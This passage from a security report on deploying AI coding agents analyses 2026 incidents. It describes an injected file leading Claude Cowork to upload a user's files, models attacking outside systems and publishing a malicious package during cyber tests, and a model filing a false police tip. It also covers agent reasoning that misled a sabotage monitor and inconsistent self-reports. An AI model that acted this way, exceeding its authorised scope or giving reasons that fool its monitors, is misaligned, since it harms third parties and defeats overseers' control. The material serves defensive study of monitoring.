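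The proxy should be outside the sandbox and cover all traffic, because a rule inside one tool doesn't restrict the others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. If a company runs only the sandbox, there is another gap, because the agent's MCP calls don't pass through the company's firewall.

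Even a correctly enforced allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork needed to reach `api.anthropic.com` to work, so that address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

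Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything anyone can do at that address, including things the company never had in mind. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The build agent's short list has the same weakness. If the company allows a public git host, a malicious library with its own token could try to push the private code to another account there. If it allows a public package registry, the build can download code written by anyone. An internal git host and a read-only internal copy of the registry remove most of this risk. A proxy that permits only the company's own repository would also help, but it has to decrypt the traffic to determine which repository a request is for. That makes it one more custom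 component to secure, and Anthropic's allowlist proxy was the part that failed in Cowork. Internal servers are the better choice for companies that already have them.

Leaks through permitted destinations are also hard to find later. Anthropic warns that the log would contain only a successful, authorised call, so it favours checking tool outputs before the model reads them.

### The open test environments of July 2026

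On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The tests were hacking exercises in a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the open internet without either company's knowledge.

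A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

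Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, involving the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. OpenAI reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had given its models internet access too. An error at one supplier can therefore affect several customers, each of which may assume that someone else has checked the environment.

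Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". Stronger isolation would not have prevented these incidents, because a virtual machine with an open connection is as exposed as a container with one. In a separate case OpenAI disclosed the same month, models did leave a sealed sandbox, so a company has to test the strength of the boundary as well as its settings.

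UK AISI ran tests with internet access deliberately turned on, so checking the configuration wouldn't have helped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. If a task needs the internet, its safety depends on clear limits and a monitor that can stop the run.

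Anthropic paused its cyber tests and resumed them with new practices, which it also asked outside testers to adopt. These practices apply to models with reduced safeguards, not to ordinary customers, but most of them can also be used for the build agent.

| Anthropic's practice for cyber tests | Equivalent for the build agent |
|---|---|
| Allow connections only to the model's API, with the key outside the sandbox | Add only the git host and the package registry, and keep their keys outside too |
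| Verify the isolation before every test | Try to reach a forbidden address from each new sandbox, and stop if it answers |
| Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision | Do this in a copy without real code or credentials, after each major change |
| Confirm that the task is possible | Check that the registry is working before the agent starts |
| State limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment | Tell the agent not to contact other hosts, even if the firewall blocks them |
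| Monitor the run and end it if the model leaves the scope | Block the command, stop the agent and alert someone |

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that a task is possible because agents often look for other ways to finish when the intended way is blocked. If the company's registry is down, an agent told to fix the build no matter what has a reason to look for the missing library elsewhere. The rule about instructions comes directly from the July incidents, in which the models were told "You do not have internet access." This was false, and it may have made them less likely to treat the systems they found as real. The instruction "Do not access the internet" would have been valid whether or not the firewall blocked access.

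For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox software. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. An ordinary company without Anthropic's security staff should expect to have such errors too.

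These practices are responses to particular failures, and Anthropic didn't compare tests with and without them. The check for a forbidden address is still easy to recommend because it takes about a second and would have caught the fault behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

### Who secures what

The July incidents began where two companies' responsibilities met. A company that runs only the sandbox similarly splits responsibility for security with Anthropic. Anthropic secures the session, the work queue and the separation between customers. The company secures the sandbox image, the firewall, the worker's keys and permissions, and any session content that passes through its machines.

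Neither side can fully check the other's part. Anthropic can't detect a malicious program planted in the sandbox image, and unusual use may be its only sign that somebody has stolen a worker's key. Once the company revokes the key, the next call that uses it fails.

Some of the company's duties are easy to miss. Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, where the agent's commands could read it. A job may come with its own secret, which the company should pass only to that job's sandbox and never log. A worker that crashes can leave its copy of the agent's notes from earlier sessions on disk, where another session using that disk might read them.

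For each connection between the two parties, the company should write down who is supposed to close it and who tests that it is closed. Anthropic and Irregular each lacked the information about who does the testing.

### How the arrangements change the risks

The next table shows how the four sources of trouble change in each of the other arrangements, compared with the one in which the provider runs everything.

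| Source of trouble | Provider runs everything | Organisation runs the sandbox | Organisation runs everything except the model | Organisation runs the model too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Provider's sandbox limits the damage | Likelihood unchanged, damage disputed | Likelihood unchanged, damage disputed | Likelihood and damage disputed |
| The agent's own errors and misaligned actions | Provider's sandbox limits the damage | Likelihood unchanged, damage disputed | Likelihood unchanged, damage disputed | Likelihood and damage disputed |
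| Breach or misuse at the provider | Exposes everything the agent has | Reduced, since unopened files stay inside | Reduced further, to model requests and whatever the provider retains of them | Removed for the agent's data |
| Misconfiguration by the organisation | Limited mostly to allowlists and token permissions | Sandbox and firewall pass to the organisation | Server, database and all credentials pass too | Model server and misuse filters pass too |

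Moving the sandbox doesn't change how often an injection succeeds, because the same model reads the same text. The dispute is about what a successful injection can reach. A company can restrict its own sandbox to two internal servers, which is tighter than most hosted configurations. But a sandbox on the internal network is also closer to the company's other systems. A malicious library that escapes Anthropic's sandbox ends up in Anthropic's data centre, while one that escapes the company's sandbox may have only a weak password between it and the payroll database.

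An experiment could settle which effect is larger. Researchers would give the same agent the same broken builds in hosted and self-hosted sandboxes, plant injections in the libraries' documentation, and place a decoy password and a decoy internal server within reach. They would count the runs in which the password left the sandbox or the agent's code contacted the decoy server. They would need about 590 runs in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

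The experiment would have to use companies' real sandboxes, since a vendor's reference setup leaves out the mistakes it is meant to measure. Twenty runs at each of thirty companies would be better than 600 at one, although the total would have to rise if runs at the same company tended to fail together. For the disputed cells about in-house models, the researchers would keep the harness and sandbox fixed and change only the model. They could use the same runs to measure the agent's own errors by also counting deleted tests and changes to files unrelated to the repair.

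## What inspecting the records has caught and missed

A log can help stop an agent only if somebody reads it while there is still time to act, and it explains the agent's behaviour only if the reasons it contains are true. Anthropic and UK AISI had to test both conditions in 2026, when they reviewed their records after models had reached outside systems during security tests.

### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

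Anthropic has acknowledged that before the summer it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts (the logs of individual runs) afterwards. Sampling works well for finding common faults but often misses rare ones. The incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample of all transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including any of them.

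On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began the search that found the first incidents. To disclose any problems quickly, it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which a model might have had internet access. The agent found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed a week later.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of them contained the incident from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation it had asked to investigate independently. A company with many build agents could have a similar gap if one team's server never sends its logs to the central store. It would find the gap by comparing the number of runs on the model gateway with the number of logs in the store.

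Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is limited evidence that the search is thorough. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, and this search's designers already knew about them. The first stage could also find only failures that leave signs of internet access in the transcript, so it would miss failures such as a deleted test.

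The company could use the same two-stage method for the missing test, with a different filter. A simple rule could flag every run in which the agent deletes or disables a test, and a model or a colleague would then read only those runs. The rule is reliable and takes little compute, but it can catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

### How long failures went unnoticed

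| What happened | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | The package repository removed it | Less than an hour |
| Agents went beyond the scope of a UK AISI test | The security team noticed unusual data transfers | Noticed during the test |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| A model reached outside systems in April | Anthropic's first search | About three months |
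| A model reached outside systems in January | Preparation for METR's investigation | About seven months |

The two quickest discoveries were made without reading transcripts. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, removed the package without access to Anthropic's records. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, and the investigation that followed revealed what the agents had done. UK AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and is building real-time monitoring for future tests.

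The false tip was harder to recognise. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that involved inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear how much of the 81-day delay came before Anthropic found it and how much came after.

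A search for signs of internet access wouldn't have singled out this run, because the task required using live websites. Anthropic groups the run with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Submitting forms is an ordinary part of using the web, so to catch these cases a monitor has to check whether the form should be sent.

Long delays also make short retention riskier. A company that deletes full outputs and reasoning after three months could not have gone back in August to read the agent's reasoning from a January run.

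Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's security tests involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and first published the package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm at the first contact would have given staff several hours to stop the model.

### Why most alarms are false

A company could have a monitor read every run instead of a sample. But harmful runs are rare, so most of the runs flagged by even an accurate monitor will be harmless. If a company has 10,000 runs a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 100 harmless runs a day and detect a harmful one about once every 11 days.

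| Over 100 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful runs | 10 |
| Harmful runs that the monitor flags | 9 |
| Harmless runs that the monitor flags | 10,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the monitor's alarms is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Reading 100 alarms a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, and at that rate the reviewer finds a real problem about once every eleven days.

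Detecting every harmful run would barely help, because there would still be 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about eleven for each true one. A company should therefore be wary of a monitor whose seller advertises only its detection rate.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. Those warnings concerned training tasks rather than agents at work, but the reviewers faced a similar problem because flaws were appearing faster than they could deal with them.

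OpenAI uses a model to triage the alerts that Codex produces on its staff's computers. In the example above, suppose a second model forwards 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. The reviewer then gets about five alarms a day instead of 100, and roughly one in 60 is true, but the two stages together catch 81% of harmful runs, compared with 90% for the first stage alone.

This calculation assumes that the second model won't make the same mistake as the first for the same reason. But it may if both read the same misleading explanation in the log. The second model should therefore have some evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the firewall's record of where the sandbox connected.

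### Blocking an action or finding it later

A live monitor checks an action before it happens and can block it. An after-the-fact monitor can read the whole run before reaching a verdict, and its mistakes don't interrupt anyone's work. Even a live monitor that wrongly blocks just one harmless action in 1,000 will interfere with almost 10% of harmless runs of 100 actions.

How soon an agent's action needs review depends on whether the company can undo it. The review can wait until morning if the agent deleted a test on a new branch, but not if it leaked a password.

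In September, Anthropic tested whether its live monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

| Live monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
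| Claude Code's auto mode classifier | Would deny 66% of actions | Would deny 55% of actions | Would deny 7% of actions |

Anthropic reports that the new monitors catch the behaviour "reliably" but gives no detection rate. It built them after the incidents, so catching those incidents was a minimum requirement. The cyber classifiers would have ended all three runs, since a single flagged turn is enough. But they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. They flag hacking whether or not it is authorised, which produces so many flags in cyber tests that Anthropic doesn't use them there.

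The auto mode results are more useful to a company with ordinary agents, because auto mode is meant for ordinary work. Anthropic believes it would have stopped two of the three attacks. It would not have needed to block every action, because it brings in the user after three denials in a row. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again.

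Auto mode would have missed most of what the internal research model did. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like a normal security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. A company could create the same weakness in its own monitor by telling it that deleting files is a normal part of repairing a build.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated.

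Anthropic withdrew this explanation on 9 September, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September assessment but still repeats the explanation that the test environment misled the model and "the model believed it".

One reason for the change was a test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the history, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

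The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model was working on its task. The original model's reasoning didn't address the question in 27% of actions. But in 72%, the model described the outputs as part of the simulation, which inattention doesn't explain.

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. It later dropped to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after the history was shortened for the second time. The model's answers therefore depended heavily on what else was in its context.

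The wording of the question also mattered. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers by default and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. At least some of these answers can't have accurately reflected the model's own assessment.

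Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning mentioned a simulation, one tool detected a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Testing a stated reason by running it again

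Anthropic's main test of what caused the models' actions was resampling, or running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, usually after changing something. In the build repair, the agent's stated reason for deleting the test is that it was outdated. To check this, the company can take the call in which the agent decided to delete the test and run it 100 times with its original context, then another 100 times with a recent ticket added that shows customers still use the feature.

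Suppose the agent deletes the test in 60 of the first 100 runs. If the ticket cuts that number to five, the stated reason mattered. If the agent still deletes the test about 60 times, something else was probably driving it, such as the instruction to get the build to pass. In the trace shown earlier, that call had 11,750 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so 100 runs would cost about $3 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

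Anthropic's results differed considerably between models.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Reasoning that mentions it may be real | 11% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Actions outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a real business | Contact with the real system | 69% | 67% |
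| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access is not permitted | Contact with the real system | 69% | 23% |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopping within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that it was in a simulation | Stopping within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |

The added doubts in Mythos 5's reasoning didn't change its behaviour, although someone who read only the reasoning would have expected them to make the model more careful. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

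Opus 4.7's reasoning was a much better guide to why it acted as it did. In the original run, the model wrote that its target was a real website but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic found that more evidence that the site was real made no difference to the model's behaviour, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised did, as expected if it attacked for that reason. The model's belief that the site was part of the exercise was still unjustified. When researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

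The internal research model's results suggest that written reasoning can affect what a model does next. The researchers wrote the opening statements themselves, so the model's own reasoning may not have the same effect. Even with a neutral opening, the share of runs in which the model stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%.

The 5.5% figure also shows that a single log can mislead. In the original run, the model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, which looks like good judgement. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually continued the attack for at least ten more actions. A build agent that asks before deleting a test may also have done so by chance, so one good log isn't enough reason for the company to relax its controls.

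Resampling can also measure how long an instruction keeps its effect. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example may stop following the contribution guide's rule against deleting tests even while the guide is still in its context, so a company should repeat an important rule just before the action it covers.

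One weakness of the method is that the rerun starts partway through, so the model may continue an attack just because it had already begun one. Another is that when Anthropic reran several turns, another model had to simulate the tool outputs. Models also graded many of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

To resample a call after something goes wrong, a company must have saved the call's exact context, and the provider must still offer the same version of the model. With a closed model, the company can change a tool output but usually can't edit reasoning that the provider returns only as a summary or in encrypted form.

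### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic also tested an after-the-fact monitor that it uses mainly to look for sabotage. The monitor is a model that normally reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions.

| Run | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
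| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's repeated statements that nothing was real led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. Without the agent's reasoning, the monitor evaluated only the actions and flagged half of them.

The internal research model produced the opposite result. The monitor caught the behavior only because the reasoning mentioned the harm the model was causing. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions and tool outputs, perhaps because they gave little sign that the targets belonged to strangers. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would therefore have fixed the earlier failure but made the monitor miss this case.

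A company could run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning and investigate a run if either version flags it. This could nearly double the false alarms, to as many as 200 a day in the earlier example. The company could also keep the reasoning and tell the monitor to check the agent's excuses against the tool outputs. Anthropic plans to make its monitor more resistant to biased reasoning but hasn't published results for a revised version.

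The live monitors did better on the Mythos 5 run, but this doesn't prove that live monitoring is more accurate, because the monitors had different instructions and looked for different behaviour. Live monitoring does have the advantage that a correct alarm can still prevent the harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would answer that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad.

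A monitor could raise the alarm when an agent takes a risky action while claiming that its environment is fake. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs its reasoning dismissed the environment or the people in it as fake. That was correct in the simulations, but it would be false for an agent working in a company's repository. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

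### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal what it intends to do before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because the models reason in language people can read. It recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other methods, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

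METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) treats the value of reasoning as something to measure. It says that reasoning may make problems such as cheating easier to detect, and that measuring a monitor's performance could help people decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. Measuring is better than deciding in general whether reasoning is trustworthy, since the September results differed so much between three models from one company.

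An agent's written reasoning can also leave things out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared to suspect a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. The evidence came from tools that examine the model's internal activity. A company that compares an agent's behaviour in trials with its behaviour at work may therefore be unable to tell from the reasoning whether the agent recognised the trial.

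Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid giving such rewards, but in spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had introduced them in a fraction of its training runs. It has since added technical measures to reduce the risk. A customer can't tell from its own logs whether the model it uses was trained this way.

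UK AISI has been following these problems across the industry. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that pre-release tests indicated that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning may therefore need retesting with each new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

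Reading an agent's reasoning remains one of the best ways to investigate the agent. Anthropic still used it as its primary method after withdrawing its first explanation, and reported trusting it and follow-up questions more than resampling or internal measurements. Researchers have more experience interpreting text. To investigate the missing test, a colleague should start with the agent's note that the test was out of date, then look for the ticket or code change that would confirm it.

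### An experiment on what monitors should read

The evidence supports reading an agent's reasoning without assuming it is accurate, but it doesn't settle what a monitor should receive. Researchers could test this by giving one monitor the same set of runs in three versions. The first would contain only the actions and tool outputs, the second would add the agent's reasoning, and the third would also instruct the monitor to ignore any claim that the outputs don't support.

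The set should include harmful runs in which the agent admits what it is doing, harmful runs in which it makes excuses, and harmless runs. The excuses should come from agents, because excuses written by researchers might be easier to see through. People who know what happened in each run should label the runs beforehand.

The researchers would adjust each version to raise false alarms on 1% of the harmless runs, then compare how many harmful runs each caught. Otherwise, a version could seem better just because it flagged more runs overall. With about 4,000 harmless runs, they could measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.3 percentage points. If they tested each version on different runs, they would need about 170 harmful runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share caught. They would probably need fewer if they tested all three versions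 on the same runs.

If the second version catches more runs than the first, the reasoning is useful even to a monitor that doesn't check it. If it catches fewer of the runs with excuses, the monitor relies too much on that reasoning. The third version would justify its extra resources only if it kept the gain on runs with admissions and avoided the loss on runs with excuses. The researchers should report results separately for each agent model, because an average could hide the results of a model like Mythos 5.
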